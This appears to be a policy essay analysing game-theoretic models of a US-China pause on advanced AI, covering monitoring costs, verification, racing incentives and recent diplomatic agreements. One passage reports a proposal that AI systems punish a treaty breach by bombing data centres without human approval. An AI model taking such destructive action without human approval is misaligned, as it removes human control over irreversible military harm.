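Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspections. If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because a country that cheated after that would not have time to catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36.

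Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than any of these. The most direct remedy would be to limit compute. The follower's window shrinks only because chips accumulate, so if both countries froze their stocks, the window would stay at 12 months or more. This supports Forethought's preference for stopping hardware growth, provided neither country secretly improved its software.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, which is that a country loses security when it opens its sites to inspection. Including this loss makes the agreement end sooner. If the loss were 0.3 for each country, its gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. The smallest workable window would rise to 8.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 12.

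### Why near-equal rivals need more monitoring

A lead gives the leader time to respond to cheating, because the follower has to close the gap first. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could close it in 4.4 months instead of 12. It relies on its own research, so it doesn't slow down when there is less left to copy. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan finds that such an agreement could never start at the original cost of monitoring, but could at half that cost.

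If the two countries are exactly equal, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once. No amount of monitoring can prevent that, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead does little harm. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but it can't start if six months is enough.

Plan A would bring China's compute and algorithms much closer to America's. More equal shares might satisfy Beijing, but they would also leave each side less time to respond if the other broke the deal. Forethought adds that if the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed.

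### Which numbers are assumed

The exact months in Gan's results depend on inputs he chose for illustration. No evidence supports his figures for how much the two countries value survival and strategic control, or for the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Compute may also be growing more slowly than he assumes, since Dean's forecast implies a doubling about every ten months. Slower growth would make the agreement last longer.

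Other assumptions probably make cooperation look too durable. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. He also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

In the model, a follower overtaking the paused leader counts as a serious loss in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to surpass human scientists in every field. If all that mattered was who reached that point first, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

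The threat to restart can also fail if the leader considers a race too dangerous. In the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but the AI Futures Project's more pessimistic judgements imply a chance of about 80 percent if the race begins at the start of the pause. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat would not deter cheating. Safety research would make the threat believable after about six months, and cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

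I would not rely on any particular month in these results, but the shrinking window is a more robust finding.

### When is restraint in a state's own interest?

Gan starts with two countries that both prefer a shared pause to a race. Two other models address when governments would have that preference and act on it.

In RAND's prisoner's dilemma study, Abraham and colleagues let each country develop human-level AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. Accelerating alone is worthwhile when

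(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and *x* is 30 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16. If the danger reduces each country's payoff by 10, both accelerate and each expects 50, instead of the 60 each would expect if both held back. If the danger reduces each country's payoff by 30, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Both might still accelerate out of mistrust, so they need some way to verify each other's restraint.

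Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AI brings in some income before it reaches human level. In the example where the danger costs 10, a country that accelerates alone has a net benefit of 6 if human-level AI arrives in that round. If countries stick to one strategy and the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable when the normal pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the normal pace has to earn at least 6 more. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep while human-level AI still seemed far away.

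Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, with disastrous results for both. The outcome depends on the cost of that disaster, the advantage of winning, the gap between the states, and how far luck decides the race. There are four possibilities:

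- **Safe Harmony:** both fear disaster enough to pause whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races because this is its chance to overtake.
- **Preemption:** both race because each fears losing more than it fears disaster.

Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states. The harm from a disaster is measured relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

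| Advantage of winning | Role of luck | Both race if disaster costs less than | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Small (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all | Larger (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value | Small (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. A smaller prize for winning makes a moratorium easier, which is a reason to promise the loser a share of the benefits.

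A large gap between the rivals causes a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both took the same precautions. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If the winner takes all, luck plays a small role and the loss from a disaster is 2, the leader will pause anyway and the laggard will race.

Roussel and colleagues interpret luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that this uncertainty favours a pause. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so the formulas don't cover the case where superintelligence is impossible. The result is better read as showing that states have less reason to cut corners when speed does little to decide the winner.

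They conjecture, without modelling it, that a moratorium would be stable in more cases when states don't know who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of accidents gives this some support. That uncertainty could also make the moratorium harder to negotiate. A moratorium preserves whatever lead exists, and two states that disagree about the size of that lead may also disagree about what the lagging state should get in return.

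Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing polls, warnings from researchers and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. The polls are American, and the evidence shows little about what Chinese leaders believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments assess the danger in the same way, so greater fear in only one government may not be enough.

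### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are still far from agreeing on a limit on compute that each could verify. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for handling incidents, and in November they reached an understanding on human control of military AI. None of these steps caps chips or training runs, or gives either side the right to inspect the other's data centres.

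The incident channel could still prevent some dangerous mistakes. If an American training run failed suspiciously, Washington could ask Beijing about it before retaliating. A denial would prove little, because China would also deny sabotage it had committed. But China might have evidence that pointed to an accident or to another country, and both governments would want to avoid a conflict that a third state had provoked.

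The understanding on military AI would be difficult to verify. A weapon that needs an officer's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. The understanding is also hard to reconcile with Forethought's suggestion that AI systems should punish a breach by bombing data centres without human approval.

Another weakness of informal understandings is that each side can interpret them differently. Beijing's complaint about the November rule on rented chips was a dispute of this kind. A written limit on compute, with definitions as exact as those in the MIRI draft, would leave less room for such disputes.

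The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of their interview with him. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they build largely on American progress. Gan's example partly supports him. In it, a leader that stopped alone would stay ahead for about 12 months, which would give Washington that long to persuade Beijing to stop as well.
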